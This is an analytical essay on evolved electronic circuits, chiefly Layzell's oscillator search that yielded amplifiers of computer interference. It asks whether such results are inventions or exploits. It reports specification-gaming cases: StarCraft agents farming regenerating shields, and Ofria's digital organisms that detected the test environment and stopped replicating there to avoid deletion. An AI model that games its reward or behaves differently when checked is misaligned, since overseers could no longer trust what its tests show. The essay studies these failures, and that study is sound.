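An oscillator contains an amplifier that feeds some of its output back to its own input, which keeps the signal going. The length of each cycle usually depends on a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which limits how fast the charge can flow in or out. The resistance multiplied by the capacitance is the *time constant*, and a larger time constant means a lower frequency. Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, compare this with a piano, in which the thickness and tension of a string set the note.

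Layzell's target was 25 kHz, or one cycle every 40 microseconds. In a textbook two-transistor oscillator, a cycle lasts about 1.4 time constants, so the time constant would have to be about 29 microseconds, which a 10,000-ohm resistor and a 2.9-nanofarad capacitor would provide. A capacitor that size takes up far more silicon than a transistor, so designers usually put it outside the chip, which adds to the cost. Layzell therefore tried to evolve an oscillator with a precise frequency from ten bipolar transistors and no capacitors. Thompson's tone circuit had already shown that evolution can find a way to measure tens of microseconds without a capacitor.

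The task still looks hard, because the stray capacitance between two neighbouring tracks on a circuit board might be only 10 picofarads. A time constant of 29 microseconds would then require a resistance of nearly 3 million ohms, and a closed switch has about 50. The resistance would have to come from a less obvious source, such as a transistor that is almost switched off.

It is also hard to get any oscillation at all. A loop of digital gates will probably oscillate even if nobody wants it to, but a transistor amplifies only if its resting voltages and currents lie within a narrow range. Outside that range it is stuck on or off. Random connections almost never put enough transistors into that range at once, as Layzell confirmed in preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. He therefore added the shaping term, which rewards any strong output, even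 noise.

The term is reasonable because every oscillator contains an amplifier. A circuit that amplifies the faint random noise in its own parts is partway to being an oscillator and may need only a suitable feedback path. But the term also rewards amplifiers that never become oscillators.

### The fitness function

A buffer passed the circuit's output to the measuring equipment while drawing little current from the circuit. A rectifier measured the amplitude, and a frequency-to-voltage converter turned the frequency into a steady voltage. After loading a candidate, the PC waited 5 milliseconds for the rectifier and converter to settle, then took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. Each candidate's score therefore depended on 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

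Layzell needed the converter because the PC read the output too slowly to determine its frequency. A 25 kHz signal goes through two and a half cycles between readings and a 5 kHz signal goes through half a cycle, so the two could produce identical readings, an effect known as aliasing.

Going by Bird and Layzell's description of its parts, the fitness function was:

F = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

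F = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a and f are the average amplitude and frequency over the 20 readings, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequency readings, and f_target is 25 kHz. The constant k converts frequency into volts. Layzell set the converter to give 3 volts at the target frequency, so k is 0.12 volts per kilohertz.

The amplitude a is the shaping term, and it counts at any frequency.

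The last bracket rewards the right frequency. It is largest when f equals the 25 kHz target, where it is worth 3 volts, and shrinks by 1 kHz for every kilohertz of error on either side. It reaches zero at 50 kHz, which is also the frequency at which the converter reaches its maximum output of 6 volts.

The ratio f_min / f_max measures how steady the frequency is. It is 1 if all 20 frequency readings are the same and close to zero if they vary widely. Because it multiplies the frequency reward, a signal with the right average frequency scores low if its frequency varies widely.

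The 60 Hz limit shows that Layzell had considered outside signals. Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 Hz, and its hum gets into most laboratory circuits, so he set the limit to keep the converter from registering hum as oscillation. A circuit that amplified the hum could still score on the amplitude term, and the formula has no similar safeguard against outside signals at higher frequencies.

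The formula doesn't depend on where the output signal comes from, so a circuit that amplifies a 25 kHz signal from elsewhere gets the same score as one that generates the signal itself, if their outputs are equally strong and steady.

### Three candidates compared

The following inputs are invented to illustrate the formula. Bird and Layzell do not give a unit for a, which is assumed here to be in volts like the rest of the formula. The oscillator has an amplitude a little above the 100 millivolts that Layzell required for success. The other two have amplitudes in the range he saw in circuits that did not oscillate properly.

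| Candidate | Amplitude | Frequency readings (lowest, average, highest) | Frequency part of the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true oscillator | 0.15 V | 24.8, 24.9, 25.0 kHz | 0.12 × 0.992 × 24.9 = 2.96 | 3.11 |
| amplifier of noise | 0.03 V | 6, 12, 20 kHz | 0.12 × 0.30 × 12 = 0.43 | 0.46 |
| amplifier of a steady outside signal | 0.03 V | 23.5, 24.0, 24.5 kHz | 0.12 × 0.959 × 24 = 2.76 | 2.79 |

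The circuit that amplifies the outside signal scores 90% as high as the oscillator, although its output is only a fifth as strong. With these values, almost all of the amplifier's score comes from the frequency term. The amplitude term matters most at the start, when no candidate has a steady frequency and differences of a few millivolts determine which circuits reproduce.

The outside signal doesn't have to be close to the target frequency either. A perfectly steady signal at 35 kHz would earn 0.12 × (25 − 10) = 1.8 volts. A true oscillator running at 100 kHz would earn only its amplitude, because the converter's range ends at 50 kHz. Circuits without capacitors tend to oscillate fast, since their stray capacitances are small. A real oscillator at the wrong frequency could therefore score lower than a circuit that amplifies an outside signal.

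### The ten oscillators

Layzell ran the search 20 times, with crossover, rank selection and elitism. Ten runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1% of the 25 kHz target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target frequencies. Half of the runs therefore did what Layzell wanted, though a reader of Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) might think the search ended with the radio.

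The oscillators were difficult to analyse. They might have used *beats*. Two fast oscillations with slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step at a rate equal to the difference between those frequencies, so oscillations at 10.000 and 10.025 MHz would produce a beat at 25 kHz. Thompson had earlier evolved a simulated oscillator that worked this way, with an output of about 4 kHz from logic gates whose delays were around a nanosecond. When Layzell probed a typical circuit with an oscilloscope, he found no beats.

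Layzell also simulated the circuit with all the stray capacitance he expected the real one to have, and the simulated circuit did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell think that the switches almost certainly play an important part. Besides resistance, each switch has a little capacitance and inductance, which is a tendency to oppose changes in current. The board gives access to every line, but the switches are inside integrated circuits, so Layzell could measure only their inputs and outputs.

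When he replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, so an oscillator at 25 kHz could end up at 17.5 or 32.5 kHz. Whitley and colleagues measured a spread of only 6% among four FPGAs, but transistors of the same type vary widely. Layzell's 1998 paper gives the example of the BC109, whose current gain ranges from 200 to 800, although most simulations assume 350.

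Engineers handle variation in transistor gain by designing amplifiers that work with any gain above a certain minimum, which takes about four times as many additional components. Layzell's score did not reward this tolerance because he tested every candidate on the same ten transistors. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues later made their circuits less dependent on particular parts by evolving them to work in several areas of a transistor chip.

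### The radio circuits

Other circuits also scored well, but on the oscilloscope their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell write that these circuits seem to have amplified radio signals that were stable enough over the 2-millisecond test to earn high scores. The signals came from PCs in the laboratory. The outputs were just large enough for the frequency-to-voltage converter, which responds to signals above 10 millivolts.

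A rapidly fluctuating signal could score highly for steadiness probably partly because of the converter. Layzell had to wait several milliseconds for the converter and the rectifier to settle, so the converter may have smoothed out faster changes.

Bird and Layzell don't say how many radio circuits there were, or what happened in the ten runs that failed to produce a proper oscillator. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that passed the hum of a computer straight through to the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell's paper mentions "some" circuits, and the score did not come from the oscilloscope, which Layzell used to find out that the circuits were not oscillating properly.

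A radio receiver needs an aerial, a conductor in which radio waves produce a small voltage. These circuits used the copper tracks printed on the motherboard as their aerial. An editing mistake in the 2003 article by Bird and colleagues gave the impression that the researchers had set this up themselves, and the journal printed a correction explaining that it had evolved.

The tracks were a poor aerial by normal standards, because efficient aerials are usually a sizeable fraction of a wavelength and a 25 kHz wave is 12 km long. But a computer and a copper track a few metres apart act like the two plates of a very weak capacitor, so a changing voltage on one causes a small changing voltage on the other. Bird and Layzell don't identify which part of the computers produced the signals. It may have been the power supplies, which in PCs typically switch a current on and off tens of thousands of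 times per second.

Such a weak connection can deliver very little current, so the radio circuits needed a very high input *impedance*, or opposition to the flow of current. If the capacitance between the computer and the track is 0.1 picofarads, its impedance at 25 kHz is about 64 million ohms. Ignoring the other stray capacitances on the board, more than four fifths of the voltage would then reach an input with an impedance of 100 million ohms, but only about one part in 6,000 would reach an input with an impedance of 10,000 ohms.

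The radio circuits got their high impedance from an open (off) switch connected to the copper tracks, which had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. A designer would treat an open switch as no connection, and would normally tie an unused track to a fixed voltage to stop it from picking up interference.

Layzell had evidence of the high impedance from a simple test. When someone brought a hand close to one of the non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed. Many of these circuits behaved this way, as does an electrometer, an instrument that measures electric charge while drawing almost no current. The hand may have acted through static charge or through mains hum that the body picks up from nearby wiring, but either effect would be too weak to notice in a circuit with a low input impedance.

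The hand test is good evidence that the circuits could receive faint signals from their surroundings, but it does not show where the signals that were scored came from. Bird and Layzell don't report switching off the PCs one at a time to see whether the output disappeared. That would have been harder to do with the PC that loaded and scored the circuits, but not with the others. Their explanation is still very likely, because it accounts for the weak output, the unstable frequency and the good score.

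### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the order of the switches

Before the radio circuits, a NOT gate evolved on Layzell's board had also used something outside the circuit. It stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. He had given the search two transistors and scored each candidate on 100 test inputs, half high and half low, in random order. The score was the sum of the output voltages for the low inputs minus the sum for the high inputs. A perfect gate would have scored 140,000, and a circuit with a constant output would have scored zero.

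The search produced almost nothing for 2,000 generations. Then a circuit appeared that consistently scored just above zero, and about 50 generations later the best score was around 133,000. Layzell found that the search had not connected this circuit to the zero-volt line, which is why it needed the path through the oscilloscope.

He then plugged in other boards of transistors, and the scores were almost identical. The gate transferred to new transistors better than the oscillators he evolved later. Someone who tested it only on new transistors, with the oscilloscope still connected, would have concluded that it was robust.

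Bird and Layzell report that some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. The circuits did not need the iron to oscillate, since they worked again after Layzell reloaded them, whether it was on or off. Disconnecting the iron caused a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage, despite the laboratory's good power supplies and extensive mains filtering, and this was enough to stop the oscillation.

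The circuit also depended on how it was started. When Layzell loaded the same configuration but set the switches in a different order, it did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell suggest that it needed some initial condition, such as a charge left somewhere on the board, that arose only with the original order. A pendulum clock similarly keeps going once someone has pushed the pendulum but does not start by itself. If so, the disturbance from the iron stopped the oscillation, and reloading the configuration recreated the condition needed to start it again.

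The scoring could not have revealed either weakness. The PC set the switches in the same order every time and measured the circuit within a few milliseconds, so each candidate got the same push and hardly ever had to survive a disturbance. Loading candidates in a random order would have favored those that started reliably.

Other researchers had similar experiences. Jason Lohn, whose group evolved the ST5 antenna, told Salon about experiments in which someone had mistakenly powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits, because they had evolved with the fault in place.

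### Two causes and two remedies

Two separate things made the radio possible. The amplitude term paid for amplification whatever the circuit was amplifying, and the test bench let in signals from outside that were worth amplifying. Some simple changes to the score or the bench would have affected the three illustrative candidates like this:

| Change | True oscillator | Amplifier of noise | Amplifier of outside signal |
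|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.11 | 0.46 | 2.79 |
| no amplitude term | 2.96 | 0.43 | 2.76 |
| frequency part counts only above 100 mV | 3.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| outside signals shut out | 3.11 | 0.46 | about 0.46 |

Removing the amplitude term hardly changes the radio's score, because by that stage the frequency part is worth far more. The term contributed to the radios earlier, by filling the population with amplifiers. A few changed switches could then connect an amplifier to a floating track instead of to its own output. Layzell needed the term at the beginning because the search did not get started without it, and it also led to the ten real oscillators. He could have phased it out once some circuits had a steady frequency, but judging by the numbers, this would probably have been too late to remove the radios.

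A better change to the score would have been to reward frequency only when the signal was strong. Layzell required at least 100 millivolts for a run to count as a success, but the converter responded to anything above 10. If the score had also used the higher threshold, a 30-millivolt radio would have earned points only for its amplitude. This would not have excluded a stronger radio, because ten transistors can amplify a great deal and the amplitude term would still have rewarded amplification.

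A longer test would also have helped. If the PC had measured each circuit for a tenth of a second, and the frequency readings from the radio had ranged from 10 to 40 kHz with the same average, the radio's steadiness ratio would have dropped to 0.25 and its score to 0.75. At about 8 milliseconds per candidate, 50,000 tests took less than seven minutes. The longer tests would have taken about an hour and a half, still much less than the two to three weeks of Thompson's run. However, a signal that stayed steady for the whole tenth of a second would still have passed.

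Only a change to the bench deals with the outside signal itself. Layzell could have moved the other computers away, or put the motherboard in a closed metal box, which keeps out most electric fields. Some interference could still have come in along the cables to the PC that loads the board. He could also have left the bench open and placed a small transmitter beside the board, set to a different frequency for each test. A true oscillator would have kept to 25 kHz, while a radio's output would have tended to follow the transmitter, so its score would have varied between tests. Thompson's use of several chips follows the same principle.

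If the board had been inside a metal box, the circuit would probably never have become a radio. Bird and Layzell would have counted that as a loss, since they came to see the circuit as a new kind of sensor.

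## Who calls these results discoveries, and who calls them exploits?

The Sussex researchers who evolved the two circuits wanted to see what a search would do with physics that engineers leave out, and they considered the results discoveries. Later writers, many of them interested in how machine-learning systems go wrong, have listed the same results as exploits. But the best-known collection of such stories counts Thompson's circuit as a valid solution, and two of its organisers later helped write a paper that describes the radio as cheating.

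### Physics as the purpose

In his 1996 experiment, Thompson wanted to find out what evolution could do with a chip if it could use the silicon's physics freely, without the rules of digital design. A circuit that measures time by some unidentified property of the silicon breaks those rules, but he had dropped them deliberately.

In 1999, Thompson and Layzell argued that people who want to learn from evolution must let it work in ways they do not expect. A search limited to methods engineers already know can find better arrangements of those methods but not a new method. Bird and Layzell similarly hoped that evolved circuits would reveal electronic "tricks" that conventional designers had not yet used.

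The tone circuit only partly fulfils this hope, because nobody can copy a trick they don't fully understand. Thompson himself treated the circuit's sensitivity to temperature and its weaker performance elsewhere as faults to remove.

### The radio as a new sensor

Bird and Layzell used the radio to address how an organism comes to sense something its ancestors could not. Researchers had already applied evolutionary algorithms to sensors, but mostly to optimize the use of sensors they had specified, such as by choosing how many a simulated robot should have. This doesn't explain how a new kind of sensor arises.

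Their main biological example is the mammalian middle ear, where three small bones carry sound from the eardrum to the inner ear. The bones pass the force collected by the eardrum to a much smaller membrane (about 35 times smaller in a cat), and without them much of the sound would bounce back. In fish, the forerunner of one of these bones was part of the gills and later propped up the jaw. In land animals it served as a support that also carried vibrations, and it gradually became finer and less firmly attached. The other two bones were part of the jaw joint until mammals evolved a new joint.

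François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer, who has no plan and makes something workable out of whatever is at hand. An engineer starts with a goal and keeps the parts from affecting each other in unplanned ways. Layzell's search was closer to tinkering, since it used wiring as an aerial and an open switch as an input.

Bird and Layzell argue that selection can turn a device into a new sensor only if the device has three properties:

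- *It is in the physical world.* The board was in a real laboratory, where signals from computers could reach it.
- *Its parts have no fixed jobs.* A designer would keep each transistor within its usual operating range and give it a role, but the search had no such restriction.
- *Its parts respond to many kinds of influence.* An influence that has no effect on any part cannot affect the score.

Thompson's chip arguably had all three properties, since even its temperature affected the circuit, but nobody calls the tone circuit a new sensor. The properties may be necessary, but the score must also happen to reward a response to something outside the device.

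### Pask's electrochemical ear

According to Bird and Layzell, the radio was only the second device to construct a sensor in this way. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated the first in 1958.

Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a supply that could deliver only a limited current. Thin iron threads grew between the electrodes where the most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it draws more current and survives, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. Because the total current was limited, current through one thread left less for the others, and the network that remained depended on the dish's history.

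Some of the electrodes drove an output that a person could observe. When the output was the desired one, the person raised the current limit as a reward, which allowed more growth but did not specify its form. Temperature, chemicals, vibrations and magnetic fields also affected the threads, so the network could grow into a form that responded to any of them. In about half a day, Pask trained one dish, which had no microphone, to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew another that detected magnetism and one that detected differences in acidity.

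The comparison between Pask's ear and Layzell's radio is good evidence about how a new sensor can arise, but only Pask wanted the sensor he got. He rewarded the dish for hearing. Layzell wanted an oscillator, and receiving radio signals raised a circuit's score only because the signals looked like oscillation for two milliseconds.

### Epistemic autonomy

Bird and Layzell call both devices "epistemically autonomous", meaning that the device, not an experimenter, determines which features of the world it can register. The idea comes from Peter Cariani, who classified devices by what they can change about themselves. The simplest always react in the same way. Others can learn new responses to what they sense, but their sensors stay the same. The most adaptable can build new sensors or new parts for acting on the world.

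Bird and colleagues compare a device's basic sensations and actions to letters. A learning machine forms new words from a fixed alphabet, while an epistemically autonomous one can add letters. The Khepera, a common research robot, has two wheels with 81 possible speeds each and 16 sensors that can each record 1,024 values. The sensors allow about 10^48 combinations of readings, but learning will never give the robot a sense of hearing.

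The claim that the radio determined its own knowledge of the world seems too strong. An animal's ear is useful because the animal acts on what it hears, but Layzell's circuits only amplified a signal. The more modest claim that nobody had chosen the computers' signals as an input, and that the search found a way for the board to respond to them, is well supported.

Bird and Layzell consider it impossible in practice to simulate the evolution of a new sensor, because a programmer chooses in advance which stimuli to simulate and the simulated organism only selects from that list. Following Richard Lewontin, they argue that the world doesn't come divided into a list of stimuli, because what counts as a stimulus depends on the organism. This is their answer to the possible objection that an item the organism has never used is still new to it.

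But programmers sometimes put more into a simulation than they realise. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms (programs that copy themselves) from evolving to replicate faster. His system tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stopped replicating there, so the system kept them. Ofria had not meant the inputs to reveal where an organism was. But the organisms could already read inputs, so in Cariani's terms they had formed a new word from old letters. In their 2003 article, Bird and colleagues leave open whether a purely computational process can create new basic parts, which is the safer position.

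Bird and Layzell admit that circuits like these often fail under other conditions. They compare the circuits to organisms in stable habitats, which tend to become efficient specialists, whereas general solutions evolve only where conditions vary a lot. They argue that restricting the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would also rule out results such as the radio. This describes the trade-off fairly, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the circuit to work elsewhere.

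For some purposes, working in only one place is hardly a fault. The 2003 article appeared in the art journal *Leonardo*, and one of its four authors, Andy Webster, is an artist. It proposes interactive artworks that build their own sensors. An installation that reacts to a room in ways its maker never planned could succeed as art even if it didn't work in any other room.

### Evolution in other materials

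Some researchers turned the use of overlooked physics into a method. In *Evolution in Materio*, Simon Harding, Julian Miller and Edward Rietman argue from Thompson's work that researchers should try evolution on a wider range of materials than silicon. An experimenter applies voltages or other influences to a piece of material, measures how it responds to an input, and uses a search algorithm to adjust the influences. The experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand how the material works.

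Harding and Miller tested this on the glass panel of an ordinary liquid-crystal display, which they removed from its controller and placed on a modified version of Layzell's evolvable motherboard. The search could join each of 64 connections on the panel to one of eight external lines or leave it unconnected. One line carried the input tone, one led to the recorder, one was at zero volts, and the search set the other five to voltages between −10 and 10. A population of 40 evolved for up to 100 generations of about a minute each. The output of the best tone discriminator was unstable, but it was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other.

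They assume that the display worked as a network of resistors and capacitors, but acknowledge they had not proved that the liquid crystal was responsible. When they reloaded a successful configuration, it no longer worked, and the behaviour returned only after the population had evolved for another two or three generations. The configuration alone was therefore not a full description of the working device, which also depended on something that changed between loadings.

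The same paper describes an FPGA oscillator that Lorenz Huelsbergen and others evolved. Its output was a saw-tooth wave with random spikes instead of the clean square wave that engineers expect from a digital chip, and its frequency changed slightly on another chip. A digital designer would reject such a circuit, but Harding and his co-authors present it as evidence that evolution can use the physics of the transistors. They set out to use the material's physics, so it makes little sense to accuse the search of cheating when it does so. They can still ask whether the device performs its task, which the liquid crystal did only moderately well.

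### How the collections classify the circuits

Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, searches that exposed bugs, solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected, and evolved results that resemble those in nature. Thompson's circuit is in the third group, under a heading for unexpected but valid solutions. They compare it with a program that Babak Hodjat's group evolved to forward a selected input signal. The program's rules alone were too few to do this, but it passed every test because it also relied on the order in which the software applied them. Thompson's circuit similarly relied on properties of the chip. In their view, both searches used something the designers had not considered, without defeating the purpose of the task.

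Their description makes the circuit sound more fragile than it was. They write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature, but Thompson's own tests showed that it tolerated a few degrees of warming or cooling. They also write that he disabled all the disconnected elements and then saw performance drop, whereas he clamped cells step by step and undid any clamp that hurt performance. Even so, they counted the circuit as valid, so they evidently did not require a valid solution to work everywhere.

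Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind compiled a public list of specification gaming examples from several older lists. In the post that introduced it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she says the category is somewhat vague but refers to behaviours that are clearly hacks rather than just poor solutions. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes both circuits. The "Oscillator" entry describes an algorithm that was supposed to make an oscillator but made a radio instead. The "Logic gate" entry describes a circuit that needed a disconnected gate to work, and credits the example to a 2018 post by Alex Irpan.

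The radio fits the definition of specification gaming, because it scored well but was not the oscillator Layzell wanted. Thompson's circuit does not fit it well, because he intended the circuit to tell two tones apart on that chip, and it did. The role of the disconnected cells was a surprise, but using the hardware's peculiarities was part of the plan. The entry for his circuit would be correct only if he had intended it to work on any chip.

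### Gaming an objective or exploiting an environment

The most recent collection is *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), a sequel to the 2018 paper with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who led the earlier project, are co-authors, as is Krakovna. *AI Finds A Way* divides reward hacking, its broader term for specification gaming, into two overlapping groups. In one, the objective is flawed, and the system raises its score by doing something its developers did not want. In the other, the objective may be reasonable, but the environment contains a bug or gap that lets the system avoid the challenge. Developers usually fix the first kind of problem by changing what they reward and the second by changing the environment.

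They include an example of each from a set of training tasks based on the computer game StarCraft II, in which learning programs control the soldiers in small battles. In one version, the programs got points for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the programs let them recover and damaged them again instead of winning the battle. This counts as gaming the objective. In another version, the programs moved their soldiers outside the area where they could control them. The game's own computer player then took over and fought quite well, and the programs got the reward.

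Dharna and colleagues classify this second trick as exploiting the environment, because the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary. They say the trick would belong in the other group if the researchers had instead penalised the programs for leaving the area. The programs would have done the same thing in both cases, so the category here depends on how the researchers fixed the problem.

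The radio belongs in both groups because it had two causes. The amplitude term was a flaw in the objective, and the outside signals were a flaw in the environment. The StarCraft rule would put the radio in the first group if the repair were a stricter score, and in the second if the repair were a shielded board.

Dharna and colleagues put the radio in the environment group, but their explanation relies partly on the fitness function, which they say rewarded any output, even noise. Bird and Layzell report no repair, so the StarCraft rule can't be used to classify the radio.

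The boundary between an exploit and a valid solution has also moved between the two collections. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues counted the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows as valid. The 2026 paper describes a simulated humanoid that fell over and slid along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. The researchers had removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, to see which ways of moving would appear. Dharna and colleagues note the similarity to the elbow-walker, but they call both results exploits and put the humanoid in the chapter on reward hacking.

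### Errors in the 2026 account of the radio

Dharna and colleagues say they checked their anecdotes for historical accuracy, but their account of the radio differs from the 2002 paper in several ways.

They describe a search that was supposed to produce an oscillator and produced a radio. The most important difference from Bird and Layzell's account is that they leave out the 10 runs out of 20 that produced real oscillators, which makes the fitness function look worse than it was. They also describe a single circuit with a nearly perfect score, while Bird and Layzell mention "some" circuits with high scores.

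They credit the experiment to Bird and Layzell jointly, and say the two wanted to explore evolutionary tinkering and left out capacitors to force an unusual solution. The 2002 paper attributes the board and the oscillator experiment to Layzell alone. He left out capacitors to save money, and the paper uses the idea of tinkering to interpret the results. The mistake about credit is understandable, because the abstract of the 2003 article by Bird and colleagues says "the authors" conducted the experiment, although its main text names only Layzell.

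The 2026 paper joins sentences from two different sections of the 2002 paper into one quotation. The first part is about the radio. The second, which says that evolution may use any physical characteristic that influences a circuit, follows the stories of the oscilloscope and the soldering iron and sums up those results too. In the original, Bird and Layzell go on to say that if they restricted the search, they would lose the chance of new sensors. A reader could take the joined quotation for a warning, but Bird and Layzell were partly defending unrestricted search.

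### The facts both sides accept

None of these errors changes the central facts. Both sides accept that the radio circuits scored well without oscillating properly, and that the fitness function rewarded amplifiers. The circuits broke no rule, because the search had no rule against using outside signals. Both sides agree that a simulation would not have produced the radio. Bird and Layzell say this is why physical devices can construct new sensors. Dharna and colleagues give the same explanation and write that "cheating in this way" was possible only in a physical medium.

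The radio failed as an oscillator by Layzell's own standard, since its output was too weak and unsteady. Bird and Layzell called it a discovery when answering a different question, about where new senses come from. Dharna and colleagues want to warn people who deploy learning systems in the real world that anything that can influence a score, including laboratory equipment and people, may become part of the solution. Given that concern, it is a bad sign if a system finds an input that nobody knew about, even when the result is harmless.

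The disagreement about Thompson's circuit is similar. Everyone accepts that it distinguished the tones in a way no designer had planned, and that it worked less well on another chip. For someone studying what evolution can do with silicon, the experiment succeeded. For anyone else, the circuit fell short only if the task included working on other chips.

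## Which tests tell an invention from an exploit?

People on both sides accept the same facts about Layzell's radio and still call it different things, so another measurement of the circuit would not settle the argument. A test that anyone could apply to any device might help. There are six plausible candidates:

- *Endorsement.* The person who set the task learns how the device works and still accepts it as a solution to that task.
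- *Conditions of use.* The device performs the task on the hardware, in the places and at the temperatures of its intended use, including ones the search never tried.
- *Own function.* The device still performs the task after someone removes everything around it that the task doesn't mention.
- *Real physics.* Every effect the device depends on exists outside the model that scored it.
- *Explanation.* Somebody understands the device well enough to predict what it will do under a change nobody has tried.
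- *Legal standards.* The device is new, not obvious and useful, and its makers can describe it so that other skilled people can make it.

The five cases to judge are NASA's single-wire antenna, Thompson's tone circuit, Layzell's ten working oscillators, his radio circuits, and the NOT gate that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

### Endorsement by the designer

Of the six tests, endorsement is the closest to the usual definition of specification gaming, which depends on what the person who set the objective wanted. Lohn's group knew how its antenna worked and accepted it. Thompson had set out to see what a search could do with silicon, so he accepted the tone circuit despite its faults. Layzell did not accept the radio as an oscillator, and he probably would not have accepted a NOT gate that needs a laboratory instrument attached to its output. He counted the ten oscillators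 as successes but never found out how they work, and he would presumably withdraw his approval of any that turned out to take its timing from the laboratory lights.

The test is applied after the designer has learned how the device works, because first reactions are unreliable. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind on a move by AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make that type of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. The move helped AlphaGo win, and Silver says it is now part of what Go players know.

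Layzell's reaction to the radio is the strongest counterexample to the test "would you endorse it?". He told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a common problem in an original way. His co-author Jon Bird called the radio an "intuition pump", a vivid example that helps people think about a problem. So the designer enjoyed a device that later writers describe as cheating. This doesn't refute the test, because he liked the circuit as a curiosity and not as an oscillator, but it shows that the test is of little use unless it specifies what the device is being endorsed as.

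Two engineers with the same specification could also disagree about whether a circuit is an invention or an exploit. Lohn told Salon that electrical engineers fall into two schools, those who accept any black box that meets the specification and those who need to know what is in the box.

### Performance in the conditions of use

The antenna passes this test best, since it worked in orbit for the whole mission. The tone circuit passes if it only has to work on one chip at about the temperature of Thompson's laboratory, but fails if it has to work on any chip of that type. The ten oscillators worked on their own board, but replacing the transistors changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron. The radio circuits fail even in the laboratory with all the computers running, because their output was weak and its frequency drifted. The NOT gate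 worked with new transistors, but only with the oscilloscope connected.

A circuit can be an invention even if it behaves differently on another chip. Many people miss this because they use a simpler version of the test and ask only whether the circuit works on another chip. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) compares Thompson's result with *physical unclonable functions*, which are circuits whose output depends on small accidental differences between chips and can therefore serve as an ID. One common design puts many identical chains of cells on a chip, lets each chain oscillate, and ranks the chains by speed. A forger who copies the layout perfectly still gets a chip with a different order. With 35 chains there are 35! possible orders, or about 10^40, so the order can carry at most log₂(35!) ≈ 133 bits, though noise reduces this in practice.

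A physical unclonable function would be useless as an ID if its output were the same on every chip. But the design works on every chip, because each one produces its own stable number, and the manufacturer can promise this to a customer before making the chip. Thompson could not make such a promise about his tone circuit. The comparison therefore doesn't justify calling the tone circuit an invention, but it shows that the test has to refer to the conditions of use and not to chips in general.

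Prototypes are a better counterexample to the test as stated above. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first transistor in December 1947, using a spring to press strips of gold foil onto a piece of germanium. Early transistors of this type were fragile, varied a good deal from one to the next, and were far from ready for ordinary equipment, but people still call the transistor an invention. A device can fail this test for years while its makers improve it. Thompson similarly saw his circuit as a first step.

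### Borrowed timing and the function of the device

An oscillator is supposed to produce its own signal, so the obvious objection to the radio circuits is that they picked up a signal from computers instead of generating one. The NOT gate also depended on an outside object, but only for a path to zero volts.

The ten oscillators are harder to judge, because Bird and Layzell do not report testing them inside a metal box or with the laboratory's computers off. However, the frequency of a typical oscillator shifted when Layzell changed its transistors. A circuit that copied a 25 kHz signal from elsewhere would have kept that signal's frequency whichever transistors amplified it, so the oscillator was setting its own timing. The shift counts against the oscillators under the conditions of use, but it supports them here.

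The antenna draws power from a transmitter and uses the satellite's deck as part of its surroundings, but the task included both. The tone circuit needed a steady room temperature, which the task did not mention. Still, the room's temperature carries no information about which tone is playing, so the circuit itself distinguishes the tones.

Mains-synchronised clocks, which have no accurate timekeeper inside, are the best argument against this test. In Europe, such a clock counts 50 cycles of the mains supply as one second, so it runs slow when the grid does. Early in 2018, a dispute over electricity between Serbia and Kosovo held the continental European grid below 50 Hz for weeks. The average frequency was about 49.996 Hz, or 0.008% too low, which adds up to 5.8 minutes over 50 days. The grid operators' association ENTSO-E reported that clocks were running nearly six minutes late.

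A radio-controlled clock relies even more openly on an outside signal. In Britain it picks up a 60 kHz time signal broadcast from Cumbria and uses it to correct a cheap quartz crystal. The receiver amplifies a weak low-frequency signal from somewhere else, as Layzell's circuits did. People buy these clocks because they get their timing from that signal.

The difference is what each device was for. A clock has to show the same time as everybody else's, wherever that time comes from. The outside signal is part of the product's description, and somebody is responsible for maintaining it. Layzell's task was to generate a signal, and nobody had promised that the computers would stay on or that their interference would stay near 25 kHz.

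Borrowing is therefore acceptable if the task allows it and the source will be available in use. Judging by the simulation that Bird and Layzell report, adding one resistor could make the oscilloscope-grounded gate meet both conditions. No change that simple would turn the radio into an oscillator.

### Physics that exists only in the simulator

All five devices rely on real physics, since somebody built and measured each one. The test matters for designs that exist only in simulation, and the clearest cases come from a game.

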